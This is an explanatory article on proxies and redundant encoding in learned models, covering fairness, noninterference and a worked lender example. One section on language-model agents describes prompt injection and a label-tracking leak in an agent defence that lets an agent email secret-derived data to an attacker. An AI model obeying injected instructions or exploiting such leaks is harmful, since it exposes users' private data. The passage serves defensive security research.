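# Why removing an input does not remove its information from a learned model: proxies, redundant encodings and claims of independence

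## Inputs, features and the information they carry

A machine-learning model can use information about a variable that is not among its inputs. Suppose a lender deletes the column that records each applicant's race, trains a model on the remaining columns, and finds that the model still approves applicants of one race more often than those of another. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods and earn different incomes, postcode and income carry much of the same information as the deleted column, and the model can learn from them instead.

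The *withheld variable*, written Z, is the variable that the lender wants to exclude. Race is the standard example, but Z can be any fact that a designer wants to keep from influencing a model, such as whether someone is currently testing the model. A *blind model* is one that does not receive Z. A *proxy* is a feature, or combination of features, that is statistically associated with Z. *Redundant encoding* is the presence of information about Z in inputs other than Z.

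### Where the two phrases come from

In *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini studied classification rules that could discriminate, and found that "taking away all discriminatory attributes" does not guarantee fair rules when other background knowledge is available. Their follow-up, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), gives census data as an example of such knowledge. A rule that refuses loans in one neighbourhood does not mention race, but comparing it with a census table of who lives there can reveal racial discrimination. This is redlining, the old practice of denying financial services to particular districts, which the 2008 paper formulated precisely.

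Dwork, Hardt and colleagues used the term "redundant encoding" as early as 2011, in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their catalogue of discriminatory practices includes replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. They called this a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring sex or race. They argued that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely fail to hide that a user is gay, because an informal earlier study had predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. They added that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows it exists.

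Hardt, one of the same group, repeated the point for a general audience in the 2014 essay *How big data is unfair*, where he described race and gender as "redundantly encoded" in any sufficiently rich set of features. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because of redundant encodings, and cited the 2008 paper for the idea. Their quotation marks around the phrase suggest that it was already in use. Barocas and Selbst (2016) addressed the wider problem for lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law article first posted in 2014, which explained that data mining can discover useful regularities that are really "preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) formally defined unawareness, counting a predictor as fair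 in this sense if "protected attributes are not explicitly used in the prediction process".

### Models, channels, features and probes

A *learned model* is a function whose settings come from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses a spam filter as an example. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, and these labelled e-mails are the *training data*. The computer finds which characteristics go with each label, and the resulting set of correlations is the model.

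The choice of label matters a good deal. If a lender trains a model on its past decisions, the labels record what loan officers did, which may differ from what they should have done based on a careful forecast of repayment. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using earlier admission files as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so.

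An *input channel* is a named place where data enter a model, such as a column in a table, a field in a form or a part of a prompt. A *feature* is an attribute of the case that the model can draw on, and one channel may supply several. An address line, for example, gives both the postcode and the distance from home to work. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the American employment regulator that Evolv, a company that sold hiring software, had found this distance to be one of the best predictors of staff turnover. Evolv dropped it, knowing that residential segregation could make it correlate closely with race. A proxy can also be a combination of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, which reveals it only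 through a combination of features.

Most modern models compute many intermediate numbers between input and output. A neural network does this in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each such list, or vector, is a *representation* of the input. Its entries rarely have names, so nobody can look for a "race" entry and delete it. To test whether the vector carries information about race, a researcher runs many applications through the model, records the vector for each, and trains a separate predictor, called a *probe*, to predict the applicant's race from the vector alone. If the applicants fall into two groups of equal size, 50% accuracy on new cases is no better than chance, while 90% accuracy shows that the vector carries a lot of information about race.

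### The lender's data

As an example, an invented lender has 2,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Z denotes group membership. Applicants live in one of two postcodes, North or South. In group A, 90% live in North, and in group B, 90% live in South, so postcode correctly predicts group for 90% of applicants. The lender approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the approval rate was the same in both postcodes.

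| Group | Postcode | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 900 | 630 | 70% |
| A | South | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | North | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| B | South | 900 | 360 | 40% |

The lender now deletes the group column and keeps only the postcode as an input. Everything the model computes is then a function of the postcode, so no probe can guess an applicant's group correctly more than 90% of the time on average.

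### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable with possible values z, each with probability p(z), it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Before an observer learns an applicant's postcode, the applicant is equally likely to come from either group, so the entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Once the observer learns that the applicant lives in North, the probability of group A is 0.9, and the entropy falls to −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. This quantity is usually written H(0.9), and by symmetry it is the same for South.

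*Mutual information* is the average fall in entropy. I(A;B) is the number of bits that knowing A gives, on average, about B, and it is the same in both directions. For the lender,

I(Z; postcode) = H(Z) − H(Z | postcode) = 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits.

So a postcode that identifies the group correctly nine times in ten supplies a little over half of the information in the deleted column. Even a small number of bits can accompany a large disparity. The same calculation for group and past approval gives only about 0.07 bits, although the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Group B's rate is 57% of group A's, well under the 80% that American lawyers use as a rule of thumb for disparate impact, which Hardt and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier definitions.

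Researchers also measure proxy strength by AUC. Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features, then compute the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1. The lender's postcode would score 0.9. Mutual information has the advantage of being exactly zero when two variables are independent, which is why *Wrong side of the tracks* (2014) could use information theory to degrade a model's predictions so that they decorrelate from protected variables.

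### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are *independent* when the probability of every pair of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. Their mutual information is zero exactly when this holds. Group and postcode are not independent. Half the applicants belong to group A and half live in North, so under independence a quarter of them, 500 people, would belong to group A and live in North, but the table has 900 such applicants.

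*Conditional independence* is independence among cases that share the value of a third variable. In the lender's records, approval and postcode are conditionally independent given the group. The approval rate for group A is 70% in both North (630/900) and South (70/100), and the rate for group B is 40% in both. Across the whole pool, however, approval and postcode are associated because most people in North belong to group A, and a blind model can learn that association.

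This makes the lender an unusually pure case, because its postcode helps to predict approval only by helping to predict the group. Evolv's commuting distance was harder to judge, because a long journey may well make people quit whatever their race. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must be linked to a protected class before the link is worrying, or how relevant the feature must be to excuse the link.

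### Five claims in one sentence

"The model does not depend on Z" sounds like one claim. It can express at least five.

1. The model does not receive Z. No input channel holds it, which is true of the lender's model from the moment the column goes.
2. The model does not contain Z. Nobody could recover Z from its inputs or its representations any better than by guessing, and a postcode worth 0.53 bits is enough to make this false.
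3. The model does not use Z. A model may receive the group column, or carry information about it internally, and still give it no weight in the decision.
4. The model does not use a stand-in for Z. A model that ignores the group column and scores applicants by postcode satisfies the third claim and fails this one.
5. The model's outputs do not vary with Z. Both groups receive each decision at the same rate, which can happen even in a model full of proxies if their effects cancel.

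For a named input, the exact form of the third claim is *noninterference*, meaning that changing that input while holding all the others fixed never changes the output.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "proxy", which people use for both the second and the fourth claims. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the world, and it can be true of a city where no lender has ever looked at a zip code. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how a particular model works. Tschantz separates a feature's *capacity* to recreate the sensitive attribute from its *use* in producing the decision, and separates both from *bottom line impact*, the association between the attribute and the decisions. He treats capacity as a matter of degree, and warns that an auditor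 could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many features, because one variable can be slightly informative about another in so many ways.

The fifth claim is called *demographic parity* in the fairness literature. Hardt and colleagues object that it would forbid even a perfect forecast of who will default whenever the groups default at different rates. They also object that it would let a lender approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. Their alternative, *equalized odds*, requires conditional independence, meaning that the decision must be independent of the group among people who will repay, and also among people who will default. The lender could then approve the groups at different overall rates if they repaid at different rates. The table doesn't show whether they did, because it records approvals but not repayments.

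American law makes a similar distinction. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) explains that legal arguments about discrimination follow one of two frameworks. Disparate treatment covers a decision-maker who deliberately and openly relies on a protected trait where the law forbids it. Disparate impact starts from results. In employment cases, Barocas and Selbst told the regulator, the plaintiff first shows that a practice falls disproportionately on one group, the employer may then defend it as a business necessity, and the plaintiff may answer with a less discriminatory alternative. An employer who can show only that its model never received the applicants' race has some response to a disparate treatment claim, but none yet to a disparate impact claim.

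## Independence from a named input: noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 as a concept in computer security. It applies to a computer shared by users with different clearances. Each input and output is either *high*, meaning sensitive, or *low*, meaning that anyone may see it. The computer satisfies noninterference if runs that differ only in their high inputs always give the same low outputs. A user without clearance then sees the same screen whether or not a cleared colleague is working on secret files.

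### The formal definition

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, define noninterference for a machine that receives one high and one low input at each step and produces one high and one low output. In their usage, a channel can be a single field of a web form or the box on a page that displays an advertisement. The machine may have memory, so a search today can change the advertisement shown a week later. The definition therefore compares whole sequences of inputs.

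Let i be an input sequence, q(i) the output sequence that the system q produces from it, and low(·) the operation of deleting everything high from a sequence. The system has noninterference from high to low if, for every pair of input sequences i and i′,

low(i) = low(i′) implies low(q(i)) = low(q(i′)).

A model that scores each case separately, like the lender's, has no memory, which simplifies the definition. If z is the high input and x is all the others, noninterference means that f(z₁, x) = f(z₂, x) for every x and every pair of values z₁ and z₂. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Teuber and Beckert use this form to study fairness, with race, gender or age as the secret. The property concerns pairs of runs, as they point out, so a single loan decision cannot show whether the program used the applicant's race.

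A system that acts partly at random can give different outputs on identical inputs, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. If Q(i) is the probability distribution over output sequences for input i, probabilistic noninterference requires that

low(i) = low(i′) implies low(Q(i)) = low(Q(i′)),

where low(Q(i)) is the distribution over the low outputs alone. A lender that approved at random, with a 70% chance for group A and a 69% chance for group B, would violate this, although either decision is possible for anyone.

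Noninterference is so strict that even a good password checker fails it, because its reply has to depend on the secret password. Teuber and Beckert therefore define a weaker version, in which a designer sorts cases into classes and the protected attribute may change the outcome only if it changes the class. Their example is a loan program that requires a higher credit score from borrowers near retirement. An auditor can dispute this exception specifically because the designer has written it down as a class.

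### Interference as a causal effect

Tschantz and colleagues proved that interference is equivalent to a causal effect as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it. Pearl's definition uses a *structural equation model*, a set of variables in which each has an equation that computes it from others, except for background variables, which have a probability distribution instead. To represent an experiment, the researcher removes the equation for a variable X and sets X to a chosen value. X has an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if two settings of X give Y different distributions.

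Their Theorem 3 states that a system has probabilistic interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs affect the low outputs.

The proof translates the machine into a structural equation model. Each time step has variables for the machine's state, inputs and outputs, and the machine's transition rule becomes the equation for the next state. Two background variables at each step represent the behaviour of the high and low users. Tschantz and colleagues then show, by multiplying probabilities one step at a time, that intervening to set the model's inputs gives the same distribution of low outputs as the machine. The two sides of the theorem are then the same statement in different notation. The argument assumes a finite-state machine and a model without circular equations, and it applies only when every low input in the sequence is fixed.

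Both users' behaviour can feed into both inputs, so the model allows the high and low inputs to be strongly correlated. Setting the inputs by hand removes that correlation. For the lender, the theorem therefore covers what happens when somebody edits the group field on an application and leaves its proxy, the postcode, unchanged, but not what would have happened if the applicant had grown up in the other group, and so probably in the other neighbourhood.

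Whether a system satisfies noninterference also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Tschantz and colleagues describe a case in which Google passes a user's sensitive input to an advertiser, the advertiser changes what it sends back, and Google then shows a different advertisement. Google alone may satisfy noninterference here, because the advertiser's message counts as one of its low inputs, but the system made up of Google and the advertiser does not. A lender could be in the same position if it sent the group field to an outside firm and received a "risk score" in return.

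### What an outside analyst can establish

In a 2014 paper, Tschantz and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to know how a website uses her data can ever be certain that it uses a particular input. She has no access to the site's program and cannot see or set its internal state. She knows little about the program's surroundings, observes only some of its outputs and controls only some of its inputs.

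An analysis is *sound* for interference if it never reports interference where there is none. Their Theorem 1 is that any black-box analysis that ever reports interference is unsound. Suppose the analyst sends a site a series of inputs, records the outputs and concludes that the site has interference. Another site could play back those same outputs whatever inputs it receives. The analyst would see the same thing and reach the same conclusion, but the second site has no interference because it ignores all its inputs.

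Their Theorem 2 also shows that an analyst cannot establish with certainty, by testing, that a system is free of interference, as long as there are at least two possible high inputs and two possible low outputs. Suppose she declares a system free of interference, and it is then altered so that a first input she did not try leads to a hidden state with a different low output. The altered system interferes, but it behaves exactly like the original on the inputs she tried.

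Both proofs hold even if the analyst can observe every input and output, but they assume she cannot reset the system. If she could return a deterministic system to the same starting state, two runs with the same low inputs and different low outputs would prove interference. A lender can do this with a copy of its own scoring model, so the theorems limit an internal audit much less than they limit a member of the public studying a live website.

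The theorems rule out certainty but allow statistical evidence. Tschantz and colleagues recommend randomly assigning treatments to many separate instances, as in a drug trial, and testing whether the outputs differ between groups more than chance would explain. This test can support a claim of interference at a known error rate. They left detecting noninterference to future work.

They reanalyse several earlier studies in these terms. In one, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for characteristically black names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names. She varied the name in the search box, so the effect she found is an effect of that input. The search page had no field for race, so a claim that the advertisements ignored any such field would have been true but would have missed what she found.

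### Why a blind model always passes

A blind model automatically satisfies noninterference with respect to Z. If the model computes f(x) and never receives z, its output is f(x) for both (z₁, x) and (z₂, x). The proof relies only on the model not receiving z. Noninterference is a slightly weaker requirement than blindness, since a program may receive and process the protected attribute as long as this never changes the result.

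The gap between this result and what people usually want from it is a premise about the data. Teuber and Beckert prove that noninterference implies demographic parity, or equal decision rates, *if the group and the other inputs are independent*. Write P(g, u) for the program's decision on group g and other inputs u, and let G and U be the corresponding random variables. For any decision d,

Pr[P(G, U) = d | G = g₁] = Pr[P(g₁, U) = d] = Pr[P(g₂, U) = d] = Pr[P(G, U) = d | G = g₂].

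The middle step follows from noninterference, and the steps on either side follow from independence, which makes the distribution of U the same in both groups.

Both of those steps fail on the lender's data. Suppose the lender's blind model approves everyone in North and refuses everyone in South. Changing the group field on an application can't affect the decision, so noninterference holds exactly. Yet the model approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a wider gap than the 70% and 40% in the lender's past decisions. Anyone who sees a decision can infer the postcode, so the decision carries all 0.53 bits of the postcode's information about the group.

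The unstated premise of noninterference is that the secret enters only through the high channel. This is reasonable in the original security setting, where someone has decided which files are classified and the definition is meant to keep those files from people without clearance. What an uncleared user types is low because that user already knows it. In the lender's case, labelling the postcode column "low" does not change where the people in the data live. Security researchers also have definitions based on information itself, including nondeducibility, which McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, classes as a theory of information sharing rather than flow.

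Demographic parity does not imply noninterference either. Teuber and Beckert give a counterexample, adapted here to the lender. Suppose half of each group lives in each postcode, and the program approves only group A in North and only group B in South. It approves half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, but editing the group field reverses every decision. Examining the program would reveal this dependence, which a statistical audit of the totals would miss.

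### Training data and access rights

The definition also leaves out any information a system holds before the inputs arrive, and a learned model holds a good deal from its training data. Two papers from 2023 extend noninterference to cover this information by treating the training data as inputs.

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, consider a company whose staff share a writing assistant but have permission to read different documents. Let D be the full collection of documents, and D_U the part that every member of a group of users U may read. The assistant f satisfies noninterference if, for any query x, any set of outputs S and any two collections D and D′,

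D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S].

Changing a document that the users are not allowed to read therefore cannot change the probability of any answer they get. One way to guarantee this is to train a separate model for each group of users on D_U alone. Another is to train a single model on public data and have it look up documents from D_U for each query. In tests on two collections of scientific articles, Wutschitz and colleagues found that lookup gave the best results and handled changing permissions better, while separate models became impractical as the number of users grew.

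A third design keeps the sensitive data in the model's parameters. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues divide the training data into security domains, such as the code repositories of different teams, and train a small module called an expert on each one. When an employee asks a question, the system uses only experts whose domains that employee may access. Ordinary systems of this type use all the training data to learn which experts to select, so the selection could leak information about a domain the employee may not access. Tiwari and colleagues' selection rules use only the accessible domains. In their tests on text and code, with simulated permissions, the system improved a standard measure of prediction quality by 38% to 62% over a model without the restricted data, and added at most 1.9% to the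 running time.

These guarantees take the permissions as given. If an open project report quotes a closed memo, the system may learn the quotation from the report, and the definition permits this because the report belongs to D_U. Wutschitz and colleagues discuss correlations between users' data as a problem for differential privacy, a technique that limits how much one person's data can change a model. They note that removing duplicate documents helps only partly. Such correlations do not violate noninterference, so they are easy to overlook.

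### Labels in language-model agents

An *agent* is a language model that plans tasks and calls tools, for example to read e-mail or send a message. Its main security problem is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the agent obeys it. Noninterference applies to agents as both a confidentiality policy and an integrity policy. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) explains that a basic confidentiality policy is that secrets do not flow to public components, and a basic integrity policy is that information from untrusted components does not flow to trusted ones.

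Engineers try to enforce such policies with *information-flow control*, which labels each piece of data and carries the labels through the computation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent planner that uses this method. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Nobody can trace precisely which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined labels of everything in the prompt. Before each tool call, it checks the labels and blocks the call if it would send data to someone not permitted to read it or let untrusted text trigger a consequential action.

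With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. Costa and colleagues state that it guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from the order of its tool calls. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would amount to forbidding public actions after the agent had read anything secret. FIDES also lets a designer approve the release of a yes-or-no answer from restricted data, because the answer carries at most one bit. One bit is very little for an attacker trying to insert a long instruction, but it is enough to reveal the lender's Z completely, since Z has two equally likely values.

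Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a subtle leak in CaMeL, another agent defence. A program sets a public variable to true, then changes it to false on a branch that runs only when a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, that branch never runs, so nothing raises the variable's label. The variable stays "public" although its value reveals that the balance is high, and the agent can e-mail it to an attacker.

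Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that blocks this leak, and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The guarantee has one exception, standard in the field, which is that secret inputs may affect whether a program finishes. The leak this exception allows is bounded. If two runs that differ only in secret inputs fail to finish with probabilities of 2% and 6%, the statistical distance between what an observer sees in the two cases is at most the average of those probabilities, 4%.

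Even a perfect system of this kind does not restrict proxies, because its labels record where data came from, not what they reveal. In Garby and colleagues' language, a value without a label counts as public and trustworthy. If a bank labels the group field "secret" and gives the postcode no label, an agent can use the postcode to decide on a loan and send the decision to anyone. This breaks no rule, because nothing labelled secret affected the decision. The bank could label the postcode secret too, but it would first have to know that the postcode is a proxy. It would have to know the same about income, surname and every combination of individually harmless fields that reveals the group.

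Some newer work measures information flow through the model instead of passing along every label in the prompt. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much a small change to one part of the input changes the model's output, and converts this estimate into a bound on mutual information. This could make labels less conservative, but they would still miss proxies. If a decision depends only on the postcode, perturbing the group field does not change it, so the measured flow from that field would be zero.

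### Guarantees for every population

The same narrowness gives channel claims their main advantage. Noninterference compares outputs for every combination of inputs, regardless of how common each combination is, so a proof of it remains valid when the lender moves to a new city, when the population changes, or when an adversary picks the applicants. Claims about rates can stop being true under the same changes. If the lender took its North-only model to a city where half of each group lived in each postcode, it would approve 50% of both groups. The gap of 80 percentage points would vanish without any change to the model, and noninterference would hold in both cities.

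Channel claims can also be true by construction. A blind model satisfies one because it never receives the protected attribute, and Tiwari and colleagues get the same effect by keeping a domain's expert switched off. For programs that do receive the attribute, Teuber and Beckert used KeY, an existing software verification tool, to verify noninterference from the code of a small loan program that bases its decisions only on the credit score. None of these guarantees requires a sample of applicants or a record of anyone's race, which many lenders do not have. A claim that the decisions carry no information about race does require some such knowledge, because its truth depends on who applies.

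## How training rebuilds a withheld variable from the remaining inputs

Training adjusts a blind model until its predictions fit past outcomes as closely as possible. If the withheld variable Z helps to predict those outcomes, any input that carries information about Z can help too, so the model can come to rely on that information without anyone programming it to.

### The averaging formula

Let the outcome Y be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let x be all the inputs the model receives. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the score with the smallest average squared error is the conditional expectation E[Y|x]. For the lender, this is the share of approvals among past applicants with inputs x. Real models only approximate it, because no dataset covers every combination of inputs.

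People with the same inputs can still differ in Z. Splitting them up by Z turns the score into a weighted average over the possible values z:

E[Y|x] = Σ P(z|x) E[Y|x, z].

Here E[Y|x, z] is the best prediction for someone whose Z is known, and P(z|x) is the probability of each value of Z given the inputs. The best blind prediction is therefore an average of the predictions that a model with access to Z would make for each value of Z, weighted by the probability of that value given the inputs. The program needs no separate step to guess Z, because the approval rates in the training data already include this weighting. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) use the same formula for insurance premiums in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. They point out that an insurer that drops gender from its data still implicitly uses the statistical link between gender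 and the other inputs.

The guess has no effect if Z adds nothing to the prediction once x is known, because E[Y|x, z] is then the same for every z. Lindholm and colleagues give an example with two permitted inputs, X₁ and X₂, whose correlations with the protected attribute Z are 0.1 and 0.9. The expected claim equals X₁ whatever the value of Z, so the best price is X₁ with or without access to Z. X₂ is a strong proxy for Z, but the price does not use it. The price still fails demographic parity, because X₁ differs slightly between groups.

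### What the lender's model learns

The lender's past approvals, by contrast, depended on the group and, within each group, not on the postcode. The formula gives a score of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67 for North and 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.43 for South. The scores differ only because the postcode changes the estimated probability of each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
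| Past approvals | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Average score, model with the group column | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average score, blind model | 0.646 | 0.454 | 0.192 |
| Approved at a cut-off of 0.5, model with the group column | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Approved at a cut-off of 0.5, blind model | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Deleting the column reduces the gap in average score between the groups from 0.30 to 0.192, because the mix of groups in each postcode reduces it twice. Each postcode is 90% one group and 10% the other, so the scores for North and South differ by (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.30 = 0.24. A tenth of each group also lives in the other group's usual postcode and gets its score, which reduces the gap between the groups to 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192.

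The lender still has to turn scores into decisions. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals count equally, approving everyone who scores above 0.5 produces the fewest errors. For the lender, this is the same as the North-only rule described earlier, with its gap of 80 percentage points.

The gap in decisions grows while the gap in scores shrinks because a cut-off treats all scores on the same side of it alike. Applicants in South have a 43% chance of approval by past standards, but the rule refuses all of them. If the lender instead approved each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the score, the approval rates would be 64.6% and 45.4%. The gap depends just as much on where the cut-off is set. The blind model approves everyone at 0.4 and nobody at 0.7, so neither cut-off produces a gap.

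The model with the group column has an even wider gap at the same cut-off, so removing the column is not what widens the gap here. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) prove that the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in the data under two conditions. The first is that the model's scores match the actual outcome rates within each group. The second is that every score below the cut-off is proportionally more common in the disadvantaged group, and every score above it in the other group. Even when a model's scores only reflect existing differences, as its defenders often say, its decisions can therefore widen them.

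### The omitted-variable formula

In a linear model, the same mechanism appears in the coefficients. Suppose the outcome follows

Y = α + βx + γz + error,

where x is a single permitted input and the error is uncorrelated with x and z. A regression of Y on x alone estimates the slope Cov(x, Y)/Var(x). Substituting the equation for Y gives

blind coefficient = β + γπ, where π = Cov(x, z)/Var(x).

The term π is the slope from a regression of z on x. The proxy's coefficient becomes β + γπ, where γπ is a share of Z's coefficient that depends on how well the proxy predicts Z. Economists call γπ *omitted-variable bias*. For the lender, let z be 1 for group A and x be 1 for North. Then β is 0, γ is 0.30 and π is 0.8, so the postcode gets a coefficient of 0.24, which is the difference between 0.67 and 0.43.

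A little more algebra shows when deleting Z helps the disadvantaged group. Let R² be the share of the variance in Z that a linear regression on the remaining inputs explains. Then

blind gap = original gap − γ(1 − R²),

where both gaps are differences in average score between group A and group B. The lender's R² is 0.8² = 0.64, and 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.36 is again 0.192. If the other inputs predict Z perfectly, R² is 1 and deletion changes nothing.

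The effect of deleting the attribute also depends on the sign of γ. For the lender, γ is positive because being in group A raised an applicant's chances. If γ is negative, the model was using the attribute to compensate group B for a disadvantage in the other inputs, and deleting it widens the gap.

In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan built an artificial hiring dataset in which this happens. Suitable women in their data had less experience than suitable men, so a model with access to gender gave men a negative weight to offset their extra experience. Women made up about 34% of applicants and 27% of those this model selected. When they deleted gender and retrained the model on experience alone, women's share of those selected fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%, because the model could no longer score the same experience differently for women and men.

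One remedy is to train the model with Z as an input, then prevent it from inferring Z from the other inputs. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a price of this kind, proposed by Lindholm and colleagues. Their method replaces P(z|x) in the averaging formula with fixed weights, usually each group's share of the population, so every customer's price uses the same mixture of groups. The lender would then score everyone at 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55, because the postcode has no predictive value of its own.

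Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, likewise propose a method that removes such proxy effects and predicts better than a model that excludes contentious inputs such as zip codes. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, suggest that the law could require firms to isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables and to collect data on who belongs to protected groups. Pope and Sydnor's method depends on data collection of this kind, because estimating γ requires a record of Z.

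### How weak proxies add up

The lender's postcode is a strong proxy, but many weak proxies can together predict the group too. Suppose the groups are of equal size, each of n yes-or-no features matches an applicant's group 60% of the time, and the features are independent given the group. One such feature carries only about 0.03 bits of information about Z. With all n features, the best guess is the group that most of them point to.

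| Number of features | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.98 |

Each feature multiplies the odds in favour of the group it points to by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If 15 out of 25 features point to group A and 10 to group B, five factors of 1.5 remain after cancelling, which gives odds of about 7.6 to 1 for group A, or a probability of 88%. The groups separate more clearly as the number of features, n, increases. On average, 0.6n features point to group A for its own members and 0.4n for members of group B, so the gap between these averages grows in proportion to n, while the random variation around each grows only with the square root of n.

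Browsing history is a realistic example. *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that visits to pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female in the United States at the time of writing, but that a typical history contains many such weak signals. The calculation above is a best case, because real features overlap. If all 25 features were copies of one another, the accuracy would stay at 60%, so only measurement can show how well real records or images reveal an attribute such as race.

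The chapter then claims that if a classifier used the sensitive attribute, training without it will produce an "essentially equivalent" classifier that uses a redundant encoding instead. This is true when the remaining inputs identify Z almost perfectly, but not in general, as the lender's smaller score gap shows.

### Why nobody can screen features one at a time

Testing each input separately and removing those too closely associated with Z is unreliable, because weak proxies that each pass the test can still identify Z together. This method can even fail completely, as a simple example shows.

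Toss two fair coins, U and V, and let Z be 1 if they land on different sides and 0 if they match. Knowing U alone says nothing about Z, because V is still equally likely to match it or not. The same is true of V. Together they determine Z exactly:

I(Z; U) = 0, I(Z; V) = 0, but I(Z; U, V) = 1 bit.

This is the *parity* example. If the lender had two inputs like these instead of a postcode, neither alone would show any association with the group, however strict the test. A decision tree could still learn from the past approvals to score one group at 0.70 and the other at 0.40, as if the column were still there. A linear regression on U and V would give both a coefficient of zero and score everyone at 0.55, so what a blind model can rebuild also depends on the kind of function it can represent.

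Testing pairs of features would catch this case but miss the three-coin version, where Z depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even and every pair of coins is independent of Z. Testing triples would catch that version, but 100 features form 161,700 triples, compared with 4,950 pairs. A better approach is to train one flexible classifier to predict Z from all the inputs at once, as Ceccon and colleagues do for their AUC measure.

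Lenders screen features individually, according to Sharma (2026) in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. He proposes a more sensitive version of the test, which looks for the range of a feature's values where a group is most concentrated instead of measuring an average association. In one of his simulations, a group that made up a fifth of all records made up about 91% of those in one such range. The feature's correlation with group membership was 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, so a screen based on either measure would have passed it. The new test fixes a weakness of the usual measures, but Sharma acknowledges that several features can each stay below his threshold and still reveal the group jointly. He works for Upstart, an American lending platform that has patents pending on the method and therefore a commercial interest in it.

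A lender could try to remove all information about Z from the inputs taken together, but this can also remove much of what it needs to predict repayment.

### Training a blind model towards equal outcomes

The models so far rebuild Z because doing so improves prediction. Training a model to approve both groups at equal rates can also lead it to rebuild Z. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied what they call *disparate learning processes*, which use the protected attribute during training to push the model towards equal rates but withhold it when the model makes decisions. These methods are attractive for legal reasons, since the finished model never receives the attribute.

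If the other inputs determine Z, so that z = g(x) for some function g, then any rule f(x, z) can be written as f(x, g(x)), which depends only on x. A sufficiently flexible model trained without Z can therefore treat the groups as differently as one that receives Z. Lipton and colleagues think that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses Z directly.

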